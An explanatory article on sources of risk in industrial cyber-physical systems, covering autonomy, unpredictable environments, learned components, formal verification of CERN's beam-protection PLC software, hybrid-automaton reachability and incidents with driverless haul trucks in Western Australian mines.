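# Decision autonomy, unpredictable environments and learning as sources of risk in industrial cyber-physical systems

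## What decision freedom, unpredictability and learning mean in an industrial system

A cyber-physical system is a machine or physical process that computers sense and control, so a mistake in software can have physical effects. Helen Gill of the United States National Science Foundation coined the term around 2006, according to *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015), and engineers now apply it to power grids, aircraft and medical devices as well as factories. On an assembly line, for example, sensors measure the positions of a robot arm's joints and detect whether a part has arrived. A computer compares these readings with the intended movement and sends current to the motors. The arm then moves, which changes the readings, and the loop repeats.

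Many such arms repeat a fixed program. Other industrial machines choose their own route, speed or order of work, operate where people and vehicles come and go, or contain parts that engineers trained on data instead of programming. Each of these features makes the machine's behavior harder to predict. None of them alone makes the machine dangerous, but people can easily confuse a machine that is hard to predict with one that is likely to hurt somebody.

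### Risk, safety functions and verification

Machine safety has a settled definition of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) adopts this definition for occupational safety instead of the broader one in the management standard ISO 31000, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives and can be good or bad. An unpredictable machine is almost automatically risky under the ISO 31000 definition, but to call its unpredictability a risk under Guide 51, one has to explain how it could lead to an injury. A press that closes every four seconds, whether or not a hand is in it, is predictable but very dangerous, while a robot that sorts foam blocks in an unpredictable order is safe if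 its motors are too weak to bruise anyone.

A safety function is a function whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems, gives an example from a process plant (IEC, 2022). To keep a pressure vessel from bursting, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers analyze the hazards to determine what the function must do, and assess the risk to determine how reliably it must do it. They express the required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL), a graded limit on how often the function may fail dangerously.

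| Level | Factor by which the function reduces the risk | Failures allowed, for a function that is seldom needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

If a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without protection, a SIL 1 function with a reduction factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years. The function reduces the frequency of the harm but not its severity. For a function that the plant seldom needs, the reduction factor is the inverse of the probability of failure on demand, so the relief valve in the example, at SIL 2 with a factor of 150, may fail about once in 150 demands.

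Many protective devices are simple. An interlock, for example, is a separate mechanism that blocks or stops an action when a fixed condition holds, such as a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate of a robot's cell. A runtime monitor tracks a system in operation and intervenes when the system nears a stated limit.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) informally defines verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements are the right ones for the system's real use. If tests confirm that the relief valve opens 1.8 seconds after the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, as required, the valve is verified. But if corrosion has weakened the vessel so much that it bursts at 2.4 bar, the requirement is wrong, and more tests of the valve against it will not help.

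Wrong requirements cause a good share of real failures. The British Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. According to the IEC's summary, the specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, compared with 15% for design and implementation. The percentages are rough, since 44% is only about fifteen incidents, but they still suggest that better testing alone will not make a machine safe.

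In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. They write mainly about automated driving but offer their definitions for other fields. They trace the gap to an unpredictable environment, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. The last cause is easy to overlook. A crane operator who refuses an odd-looking load draws on an understanding of the situation that nobody wrote down, and a machine that takes over the operator's decisions lacks that understanding.

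Lee argues that any definitive statement about a system's safety is a statement about a model of the system. Engineers can prove that the model never enters a dangerous condition, but whether the real machine also avoids it depends on how closely the machine matches the model. A safety claim should therefore state an operating envelope, the conditions under which the system should work safely.

### Two accounts of autonomy

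Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, uses the term "automation" when people know for sure how a system will behave in a specific situation, and "autonomy" when they are unsure.

On this account, autonomy removes the usual argument for a system's safety. Engineers can trace a programmed machine's behaviour in detail and treat a defect as a departure from its program. An autonomous system has no such detailed prescription, so its errors are decisions that turn out badly, and nobody can list those beforehand. Fraunhofer IESE proposes adding monitors that keep the unpredictable part within safe bounds, so that safety does not depend on parts that engineers don't fully understand. The monitors are fully automated, so engineers can understand them and argue that they are safe. The institute, which works on this kind of engineering, makes the strong claim that this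 is currently the only way to make autonomous systems demonstrably dependable.

Taken literally, the definition also has the odd consequence that a thirty-year-old control program would count as autonomous if nobody at the plant understood it any more, and would stop being autonomous once somebody had read the code.

Leahy and colleagues, who wrote for a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), find no universal definition of autonomy, but some consensus on three characteristics: independent decisions in pursuit of a goal, limited human intervention, and operation in a complex and unpredictable environment. Intelligence is not one of these characteristics. They classify a robot in an assembly plant as automated, even though it may operate independently and intelligently, because the plant controls conditions so strictly that engineers can predict all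 of the robot's behaviour, including its decisions.

The difficulty therefore depends on both the machine and where it operates. If the arm is moved from its closed cell into an aisle where people walk, it may become autonomous in the IEEE group's sense without any change to its software. For the same reason, a fence may improve safety more than a better program would. Burton and McDermid similarly observe that "fully autonomous" factories and railways already exist, but in relatively controlled or constrained environments.

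The two accounts differ on a robot that works in a locked cell and grasps objects using a program that engineers trained on data and do not fully understand. Fraunhofer IESE considers this robot autonomous. For the IEEE group, that depends on whether strict control of the cell lets engineers predict everything the arm does. A lock alone does not make the arm easier to predict, but it makes injuries much less likely by keeping people out of reach.

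Steimers and Schneider argue that no present technology should be called autonomous. In their view, people choose the learning algorithm, the training data and the task, so even a system that learns follows rules that people defined or validated, whereas a truly autonomous system would follow its own. They cite Kant for this concept of autonomy, and they may well be right about it. But the distinction is of little use to a maintenance worker standing beside a robot arm, because the worker's safety depends on what the arm does next, regardless of where its rules came from.

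A convention that borrows from both accounts seems the most useful for industrial cases. A system is automated if its behaviour in each situation is fixed and known in advance, and autonomous if it chooses how to reach a goal, so that nobody fully knows beforehand what it will do.

### How much a system may decide

Autonomy, in the sense of decision freedom, varies by degree. A single rating can't fully describe it because it has three parts: how many different actions a system may choose by itself, over what span of time, and with what authority to carry them out.

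The relief valve has two options (open or shut), a horizon of two seconds, and full authority, because it acts without approval. A program that plans the order of ten jobs for the next day chooses among 3,628,800 possible orders, but it has no authority if a supervisor must approve the plan. The horizon matters because choices multiply over time. A controller that picks one of three settings each minute makes a trivial decision each time, but over an hour it can produce about 4 × 10²⁸ different sequences, too many to test one by one.

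Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, want safety supervisors to evaluate the risk of a system's possible behaviour on operational, tactical and strategic horizons. A movement that is harmless over the next half second may still leave a vehicle with no safe way out a minute later. They consider how to distinguish safe from unsafe situations on each horizon an unsolved problem.

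Published scales of autonomy mostly grade how much is left for the human to do. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's well-known scale describes ten steps in which people hand over decision-making, and Fraunhofer IESE also reads it as a gradual transfer of responsibility. Schneider and colleagues name two more frameworks that grade independence from humans, SAE J3016 (the car industry's levels of driving automation) and ALFUS (a framework for unmanned vehicles). The full version of ALFUS also rates the difficulty of the mission and of the surroundings, so it is one-dimensional only when reduced to a single level.

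Ranking systems by how little human involvement they need puts the relief valve at the top and the job planner near the bottom. This ranking is correct, but it leaves out that the valve can do only one thing, and that the planner's schedule may contain a dangerous combination of jobs that a tired supervisor will approve.

A system's level of automation may also not show whether a person has enough time to intervene. At level 3 of SAE J3016, the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car requests it. Schneider and colleagues report doubts about whether current perception systems can detect situations far enough ahead to give the driver time to understand them. Steimers and Schneider extend the warning to workplaces, noting that a person who supervises a machine does not automatically reduce the risk and may increase it by reacting slowly or misreading the situation.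 It is therefore worth checking whether anyone given a veto has enough time and information to use it.

### Chance variation and ignorance

Environmental unpredictability is how far the conditions a system encounters can differ from those its designers listed or modelled. The term covers two situations that require different remedies.

Sometimes engineers know what can happen but not which outcome will come next. For example, castings vary slightly in weight, and a gripper slips on some of them. Burton and McDermid call this inherent randomness aleatoric uncertainty. Engineers can use measurements to estimate how often the gripper slips and leave a margin. In other cases, the model of the world is itself inadequate. A strip of loose packaging film might hang in front of a sensor, a possibility nobody had considered. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. Burton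 and McDermid use the term ontological uncertainty for the extreme case, in which a model completely omits something relevant. They add that only measures from outside the system can resolve it, because nothing inside the system indicates that anything is missing.

Lee draws a parallel distinction for models: a nondeterministic model allows several possible behaviours, while a probabilistic model assigns a likelihood to each. His examples also show that a system's behaviour can be nondeterministic without autonomy or learning. Suppose one task must switch a motor on within 21 milliseconds and another must switch it off within 42 milliseconds. Both tasks can meet their deadlines in either order, so a "correct" program may leave the motor running or stopped. Because ordinary programming languages do not express timing, combining a predictable machine with a predictable program can produce an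 unpredictable system.

Statistical methods handle random variation well, but they handle gaps in knowledge poorly. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a vehicle have less than one accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of one per million hours with 95% confidence, this probability must fall to 0.05. That takes about three million hours without an accident, or more than 340 years for one vehicle driving nonstop. Leahy and colleagues object that gathering such data would mean running unverified systems for a long time. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, so it holds only while conditions stay the same, and an event that nobody listed and that has not yet occurred contributes nothing to the estimate.

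For similar reasons, *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops with participants from industry, government and universities, concludes that open environments amplify the difficulties in every element of assurance, from writing requirements to certification. Such environments evolve, may change abruptly, and may contain adversaries. The report adds that a safety argument is useful only in its intended context and that nobody should treat it as permanently settled. A factory has an advantage over a public road in this respect because its owner can often decide what enters.

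### What learning adds

A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from written rules. When it acts as a controller, engineers call its mapping from observations to actions a policy.

Learning and autonomy often occur together, but a system can have either without the other. Leahy and colleagues describe artificial intelligence as "somewhat orthogonal" to the verification of autonomous systems. A planner that searches through written rules for a way to reach its goal can, without any training, produce sequences of actions that its programmers never considered. Conversely, a camera system trained to tell cracked castings from sound ones may do no more than display a label on a screen. It has no freedom to act, but it can still contribute to an injury if a worker trusts a wrong label.

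When a system learns from examples, engineers have no complete specification to verify it against. Rules for recognising a person in a camera image are hard to write by hand, so engineers train a neural network on examples, which take the place of a specification. According to Schneider and colleagues, there is neither a sound and complete specification of requirements nor an adequate means of analysing the learned model. Because nobody has a full definition of "person", a test can show that the network missed a particular person but not that it meets such a definition.

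A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by rewording a requirement. Steimers and Schneider consider a robot arm that must not reach for a human. Recognising humans is difficult because the state space (the set of all distinct situations that a system and its modelled environment can be in) is very large. They propose requiring instead that the arm grip only certain workpieces, which engineers can specify completely. The new requirement covers less than the original aim may suggest, because an arm that grips only workpieces can still strike a person who stands between it and the next workpiece.

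Whether a model keeps learning after installation also matters. Steimers and Schneider stress that a system with a frozen model, which no longer changes once installed, is deterministic and looks erratic because people cannot fully describe its task and surroundings. They make an exception for components that keep learning during operation. Such a component can adapt to new conditions, but it can also move away from its original specification, and it is hard to validate. As a direction for research, Leahy and colleagues propose that systems of this kind detect when changes have weakened their original verification and alert their users.

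A factory can change after a model has been frozen. Distribution shift occurs when the data a component receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. A replacement sensor with a different bias voltage can cause it, as can a change in lighting. Another of Steimers and Schneider's examples is a network trained on photographs from social media, which may fail to recognise workers in protective equipment. The correct output can also change while the inputs look the same. If a plant runs a machine faster, the safe distance from it increases, but a model trained at the old speed will still classify the old distance as safe.

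### Where these factors sit among the sources of AI risk

Steimers and Schneider listed the sources of risk that an assessment of an AI system should cover. They collected candidates from the research literature and compared them with work on quality assurance and with draft regulations and standards. When they checked the list against fatal accidents, they found that they had left out hardware.

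The finished taxonomy has eight entries in two blocks. The ethical block contains fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other block covers reliability and robustness, which the taxonomy connects directly with safety. It contains the complexity of the task and environment, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and the maturity of the technology.

In a factory, the degree of automation seems to belong under more than just ethics. Steimers and Schneider warn that highly automated systems may behave in unexpected ways that are difficult to detect and control, with risks to reliability and safety, and they concede that their allocation of the entries is open to dispute. Their treatment of complexity is more persuasive. Other researchers list an incomplete specification as a separate source of risk, while Steimers and Schneider derive it from the complexity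 of the task and environment, which they regard as the original source. This fits the case of the packaging film, which the specification omits because the surroundings contain more than anyone can list.

The taxonomy has no separate entry for learning, which is spread over several other entries. This is reasonable in a checklist for AI systems, most of which learn, but it blurs the difference between a planner that follows written rules and a trained classifier. The taxonomy also doesn't weight the sources of risk, and the accidents cited to check it were car crashes, so it is better evidence of where to look for risk in a plant than of how much each source contributes there.

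Four questions help apply these distinctions to a particular machine. What does it decide, over what period and with what authority? What can it not predict, either because of chance or because its designers never thought of it? What did it learn, and is it still learning? And what can be shown about its safety, using which model and under which conditions?

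## A safety controller whose behaviour can be checked completely

At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, nobody may enter an accelerator tunnel while the beam is running. The Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), one of CERN's large accelerators, has a personnel protection system that monitors doors and emergency handles and stops the beam when it detects a hazard. The system is authorised to do this by itself, but it has almost no decision freedom, because its program, settings, current sensor readings and stored values determine every output.

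### The repeating cycle

The protection system runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that control much of the world's factory machinery. A PLC repeats a cycle for as long as it has power. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes the steps of this cycle. The controller first copies all sensor readings into memory, where they stay fixed until the next cycle. It then runs its program from beginning to end, using only these copies, and sends the results to the motors, valves and lamps. After some housekeeping, such as handling network messages, it starts again. A cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. The SPS controllers in the access zones execute their logic every 300 milliseconds.

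Because the readings stay fixed during each cycle, a door cannot register as open at the start of the program and closed at the end. Engineers can therefore treat a whole cycle as one step that takes in readings and stored values and produces outputs and new stored values. This causes a short delay when a door opens just after a reading, because the program cannot react until the next cycle.

### From a requirement to a formula

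Engineers at CERN check PLC programs with PLCverif, a tool the laboratory developed and released as open source in 2020. The tool automatically translates a program into a mathematical model, but engineers still have to state precisely what the program should do. *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) describes two ways to do this. An engineer can write an assertion, which is a condition that must always hold at a certain point in the program, or fill in the blanks of a ready-made sentence. One such sentence states that if α holds at the end of a cycle, β must hold at the end of the same cycle.

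If α is "a door is open" and β is "the beam has no permission to run", the tool can turn the sentence into a formula like this:

G (end of cycle → (door open → ¬ beam permitted))

The arrow means "implies", ¬ means "not", and G means "always". G comes from temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms for change over time. Logicians call a formula of this kind a safety property because it means that something bad never happens, but the formula doesn't guarantee that anybody is safe, since the "bad" event could just be a lamp of the wrong colour.

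### How the search works

PLCverif relies on model checking, a method that Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France developed independently in the early 1980s. A model checker takes a formula and a model made of states and the transitions between them, and searches the states exhaustively to determine whether the formula is true (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, *Model Checking*, 2009).

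A toy version of the protection system, for example, has one door and one start button. Its state is whether the door is open and whether the beam has permission to run, so there are four possible states. The program grants permission when someone presses the button while the door is closed, and withdraws it when the door opens. The search starts with the door closed and no permission. It tries all four combinations of door position and button press, records the resulting states, and repeats this from each new state.

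The search finds three states: door closed without permission, closed with permission, and open without permission. After 3 × 4 = 12 checks, no new states remain to try, so the fourth state, door open with permission, is unreachable. The result holds for any number of cycles because each cycle starts and ends in one of the three states.

If the programmer forgot to withdraw permission when the door opens, the search reaches the fourth state, and the model checker prints the path that led there. This path is a counterexample, a specific sequence of events that violates the requirement. In the first cycle, the door is closed and someone presses the button. In the second, the door opens but the permission remains. PLCverif can save the values in a file so that engineers can replay the sequence on a simulator or a real controller.

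The toy example needs only two bits to describe its state. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible states, so adding a single 16-bit number, such as a timer value, multiplies it by 65,536. This growth is known as state explosion. Clarke and colleagues consider storing states one by one adequate for systems with about a million states, which is few for industrial software.

Symbolic model checkers handle larger systems by calculating with formulas that describe many states at once, instead of with single states. For example, the formula "door 1 is open" describes half of all possible states, however many other doors there are. Early versions could verify some systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later ones went beyond 10¹²⁰. Another method for larger systems combines the program and the negation of the requirement into one large formula, then searches for values that make it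 true. Any values it finds are a counterexample.

The second method often covers only a fixed number of cycles. For the SPS logic, a proof over ten cycles would cover three seconds. One cycle is enough when the outputs depend only on the current inputs, but a fault that involves a timer may appear only after thousands of cycles. K-induction can remove the limit by proving that the requirement holds for the first k cycles and that any k correct cycles in a row must be followed by another correct one.

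Dantas and colleagues criticise PLCverif because its default model checker gives only proofs with such a limit. PLCverif can also use a symbolic model checker without the limit, but on programs with integer timers their own tool was 400 to 2,000 times faster and finished proofs that the symbolic checker could not complete in 120 seconds. The comparison comes from the makers of a competing tool and covers only four programs, each in a safe and an unsafe version. However, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues confirm the weakness in CERN's own status report on PLCverif, where they name numeric variables as one of the main challenges.

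### What CERN checked and found

The SPS has 16 access zones, each with its own controller. All the controllers run the same program, and settings specify which doors and handles each zone contains and which safety chain they belong to. A safety chain is a group of zones and devices that stop the beam together. A central controller determines whether each chain may switch between beam and access. The zones change over the years, so the program has to be safe for every possible setting, and there are far too many to test.

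Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, used PLCverif on parts of this software before the system went into service. They describe three checks:

| Requirement | Size of the function | Combinations of inputs and settings | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a safety chain as safe only if its doors, handles and access point are safe | about 700 lines | about 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ | 41 seconds for all 16 chains | Requirement holds |
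| Switch to beam mode only under the right conditions | about 1,200 lines | about 6.5 × 10⁹¹ | 93 seconds | Violated: the written formula lacked a variable |
| Release an access key only under the right conditions | about 1,200 lines | about 6.5 × 10⁹¹ | 147 seconds | Violated: the program lacked variables |

The function with far more combinations took less time to prove, so the number of combinations is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. It matters more whether the logic has a regular structure that the model checker can use.

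In the second check, the counterexample exposed a fault in the specification, and the engineers could correct the document. In the third, they discussed the counterexample with the experts on the protection system, concluded that the program was wrong and changed it. Such a mismatch isn't necessarily dangerous, since a wrong condition can keep a key locked too long as well as release it too early, but the engineers had to know about the mismatch to judge whether it was dangerous.

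The model used to prove the first requirement includes every combination of the binary sensor readings, even absurd ones. The proof therefore doesn't depend on predicting how technicians and visitors will behave, because their actions affect the program only through those readings. The proof does not cover the hardware. If a door switch sticks and signals that an open door is closed, the program will respond as it should to a closed door.

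These checks also concerned single functions, and Fernández and colleagues ran into state explosion in other functions with more settings and inputs. CERN engineers later verified a complete program for GSI, a research centre in Darmstadt whose personnel access system also keeps people away from particle beams. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) say they believe this was the first time one organisation had trusted another to verify a whole safety-critical PLC project. GSI wrote the requirements, and two separate teams at CERN developed and verified the program. They made the program meet all the formal requirements, though Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that the verification tool may itself contain bugs.

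The GSI program also contained functions whose code the manufacturer, Siemens, keeps secret. To include them in the proof, the engineers studied the documentation, ran simulations and wrote their own versions. For one function, which checks whether a device has responded to a command in time, they wrote about 100 lines of code and compared it with the original in six simulated scenarios of 25 cycles each. The two matched in every scenario, but the proof for the whole program still depends partly on the unproven assumption that the replacements behave like the originals in all other cases.

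Across CERN's projects, incomplete requirements were the most common kind of discrepancy, which fits the British study of control-system incidents. In one simplified example, a machine in manual mode can switch to automatic mode or to forced mode on request, but the requirements don't cover the case where both requests arrive at once. Model checking helps find such gaps because it also tries combinations that whoever wrote the requirement never considered.

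### Adding choices

The SPS controllers cannot choose between courses of action. A small cart that carries parts around a workshop, by contrast, could decide at each step whether to drive forward, reverse, turn left, turn right or wait. Over ten steps, it would have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences of actions. A computer that checks a million sequences per second would need about 10 seconds to check them all.

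The workshop affects the outcome too. Suppose one of four things can happen after each action: the path is clear, a pallet blocks it, a person steps in front of the cart, or the wheels slip. Each step then has 5 × 4 = 20 possible outcomes, and ten steps have 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. The same computer now needs about 119 days, and an eleventh step would increase this to six and a half years.

A model checker can avoid most of this work by merging sequences that lead to the same state, as it did with the toy door. If the cart can be on any of 250 squares and face in any of four directions, it has 1,000 states. Trying every action and every response once from each state takes only 1,000 × 5 × 4 = 20,000 checks, or a fiftieth of a second. The result holds for sequences of any length, because what can happen next depends only on the current state.

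With merging, decision freedom requires far fewer checks than the first calculation suggests. If the cart had ten actions to choose from instead of five, there would be 1,024 times as many ten-step sequences but only twice as many checks. The search grows mostly because of extra state. If the model also records ten speeds, 100 battery levels and whether the cart is loaded, the 1,000 states become two million. Three of the simpler carts in one workshop have up to a billion joint states.

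But merging helps only if the states and responses in the model are the ones that actually occur. If the model leaves out the load, it treats a loaded and an empty cart on the same square as the same state, even though the loaded cart needs more room to stop. The search may then prove that the cart always stops before the aisle, when this is true only of an empty cart.

The list of responses can also be incomplete. If the packaging film from the earlier example covers the cart's sensor, the cart may drive on as if the path were clear while a person is standing there. The existing 20,000 checks are correct but don't cover this case. Adding it as a fifth response would require only 5,000 more checks, which the computer could do in a few thousandths of a second, but somebody has to think of the film first.

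Engineers can protect themselves to some extent by using a model that allows more behaviours than the full system has. Clarke and colleagues give a theorem showing that if a simplified model includes every behaviour of the full system, a property that holds for all behaviours of the model also holds for the system. CERN's engineers use such a model when they let every input take any value.

The disadvantage is false alarms. In an example from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' work on PLCs, one part of a program always outputs "false" and a second part reverses it, so the final result is always "true". If engineers check the second part alone and let its input vary freely, the model checker reports a violation for the input "true", which never occurs. Adding an assumption about the first part removes the false alarm, but the proof then depends on that assumption.

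A permissive model suits the protection system because the system can respond safely to every input by stopping the beam. The cart has no such response. If the model allows a person to appear on any square at any moment, someone can appear directly in front of the moving cart, so every plan except standing still fails the check. To prove anything useful about a moving cart, engineers have to assume limits on how suddenly people can appear and how far the cart travels while it brakes.

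### Speed, temperature and other continuous quantities

Braking distance depends on speed, which can take infinitely many values. Engineers can keep the model finite by rounding speed to one of ten values, but the rounding errors may add up over many steps. Many other industrial quantities raise the same difficulty, including temperature, pressure and liquid level.

A hybrid automaton is a model that combines a finite set of modes with quantities that change continuously. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, give the example of a water tank with a valve. The water level rises by 1 to 3 centimetres per second in one valve position and falls by 2 to 4 in the other. Checking safety is a reachability problem, which means determining whether the system can ever get from its starting state into a forbidden one, such as an overflowing tank.

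A safety property can be proved even when a variable such as the water level can take infinitely many values. Suppose the water rises by at most 3 centimetres per second, and a PLC reads the level every 0.3 seconds and signals the valve to drain the tank once a reading reaches 90 centimetres. In the worst case, one reading is just under 90 centimetres and the water rises by 0.9 centimetres before the next. The signal may take another 0.3 seconds to leave the controller, which adds 0.9 centimetres, and the valve may take two seconds to turn, which adds 6 more. The level therefore stays below 97.8 centimetres, and a tank 100 centimetres high will not overflow.

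This short calculation covers every way the water level can change, as long as the assumed rates are right. If someone installs a stronger pump that raises the level by 4 centimetres per second, the same calculation gives 100.4 centimetres, and the tank can overflow even though nobody has changed the program.

For hybrid automata in general, however, reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every automaton and always finish. Henzinger and colleagues prove this even for models that contain only ordinary clocks and a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause. They show that such a model can imitate a simple computer with two counters, for instance by storing the number n as a time of 1/2ⁿ seconds. This computer can run any program, so an algorithm that always settled reachability could also determine whether any given program will ever stop,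 which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

In *Reachability analysis*, a lecture on this result, Mitra concludes that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for this class of models. The theorem rules out a general tool that is guaranteed to give an answer for every plant, but a particular tank or cart may still be verifiable, as the calculation above shows. Imitating a computer also requires values of unlimited precision, which no real tank has.

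Henzinger and colleagues give an algorithm that is guaranteed to finish on restricted models, in which quantities that change at different rates are never compared and each quantity gets a new value whenever its rate changes. The second condition is awkward for physical systems. When the valve turns, for example, the water level starts to fall instead of rise, but it does not jump to a new value.

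Another restriction is to consider only a limited period. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that this makes the question decidable for models with rates like the tank's, provided that no quantity ever decreases. If quantities can both rise and fall, the question remains undecidable even over a limited period. Even in the decidable case, the method in *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) may take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the model and the length of the period.

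Practical tools therefore do not guarantee an answer. HyTech, an early tool for hybrid automata, calculates the reachable states step by step. If it finds a forbidden state, it has a counterexample. If it runs out of new states without finding one, it has a proof that no forbidden state can be reached. On some models, however, the calculation never ends.

Other tools calculate a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain all the reachable states. If this set includes no forbidden state, the model is safe. A lecture course from Verimag, a research laboratory in Grenoble, illustrates the method with two aircraft whose calculated sets of reachable positions overlap. The overlap may indicate a possible collision, or it may be a false alarm caused by the extra positions that the simplification added. For the water tank, a rough calculation might put the highest level at 99 centimetres instead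 of 97.8, which still proves that the tank cannot overflow. If it gave 102, the engineers would have to repeat it with a more precise but slower method to check whether the danger was real.

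## Driverless haul trucks in Western Australian mines

Driverless haul trucks have the workshop cart's braking problem on a much larger scale. They carry ore and waste rock through open-pit mines, weigh hundreds of tonnes when loaded, and share the roads with people.

Mining companies first used driverless haul trucks commercially in 2008, in Chile and Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, cite a count of 1,070 trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. With funding from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, they looked for incidents with automated mining equipment in many countries but found detailed descriptions only in Australia.

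### Who decides where a truck goes

A driverless truck makes few decisions by itself. Software and people in a control room plan its route on a digital map of the mine's roads, junctions, and loading and dumping areas. Controllers assign trucks to jobs and can lower the speed limit on a stretch of road. The truck follows its assigned path by satellite positioning and brakes if its sensors detect an obstacle.

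The truck therefore has little freedom to decide. It can correct its steering, slow down or stop without anyone's approval, but it plans only seconds ahead. The central software has more freedom. For example, it can move a truck lane from one side of an excavator to the other. Bulldozer drivers who were not watching their screens have been surprised to find a lane running through the place where they were working.

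In his doctoral thesis at Curtin University, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, Pascoe (2020) compared the causes of incidents with the experiences of mineworkers. One controller told him that one person looks after about 25 trucks on average, whereas a mine with drivers has 40 people who can think for themselves. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who quote this interview, add that controllers cannot see the road surface directly and rely on people in the pit to describe it. They also cite observations of controllers who worked for six hours or more without a break. A controller who has the authority to stop a truck may lack the time or information to know that it needs stopping.

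Many people still work among the driverless trucks. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, lists other vehicles, most of which have drivers: excavators, water carts that keep down the dust, road graders, fuel and explosives trucks, and light vehicles. Other workers go on foot to put up signs, inspect the ground or repair broken-down trucks.

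Vehicles with drivers normally carry equipment that reports their position to the system. The software surrounds each one with a "safety bubble", and a driverless truck brakes if a bubble crosses its path. The drivers also have a screen that shows where the driverless trucks are allowed to go. Anyone who wants to walk around must first lock the area in the software to keep the trucks out. But the boundary is visible only on a screen in the vehicle, so a person on foot can wander across it without noticing.

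### An unmarked turn

In August 2014, driverless trucks were hauling waste rock on a night shift at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. The control room operator sent one of them to an excavator on the pit floor. To get into position, it had to turn right at a junction and drive around a loop. Both were in the control system, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground.

In *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* (Report 226), the state regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a water cart approaching an autonomous haul truck from the opposite direction. The cart's driver did not know that the truck was about to turn and tried to get out of the way too late. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and slightly injured the cart's driver.

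At 40 km/h, a truck travels 11 metres every second. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, a figure chosen only for illustration, it travels another 31 metres after the brakes take hold. Obstacle detection can prevent a collision only if the truck detects the obstacle from far enough away, and an oncoming vehicle shortens that distance as it approaches.

Drivers were wrongly assumed to know about a road once it was on the digital map. The regulator blames the unmarked junction, the failure to tell drivers about it, and inadequate procedures for adding roads to the control system. It names no broken part among the causes.

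The water cart had a screen for monitoring the truck's path, but similar problems elsewhere suggest that the driver was not solely to blame for failing to use it properly. In 2019, a light tower blocked another water-cart driver's view, and the driver misread a truck's position on the display and stopped three metres from it. In a different near miss, the driver of a light vehicle lost track of the road while concentrating on a screen between the front seats. Such screens are a poor substitute for a sign at the junction because drivers have to look away from the road to read them.

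### Trucks that start again

At another mine, in December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage broke down, and two driverless trucks stopped. The mine sent two operators to drive them away manually. *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), Report 286 from DMIRS, the state department then responsible for mine safety, explains what went wrong.

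The staff believed that all the vehicles in the area had lost their connection and that no truck could therefore restart by itself. But the two trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the safety bubbles around those vehicles kept the trucks from moving.

Acting on their mistaken belief, the staff gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. When the last disconnected vehicle was deactivated, its bubble disappeared and the trucks were free to move. They sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command while the operators were trying to board. One operator got into a cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

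The trucks were in "exception" mode, in which they stand still but may start moving again once the reason for stopping has gone. A truck is safe to approach only in "suspended" mode. Indicator lights show which mode a truck is in, but the operators did not notice them, and the trucks did not detect that people were about to board.

The staff had assumed that a truck that stops during a network failure will stay where it is. The failure of the communications trailer only made the trucks stop, and the movement that endangered the operators came from trucks that were working correctly. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe the incident as a loss of control with every system working as designed, which is not quite right, because the trailer had failed.

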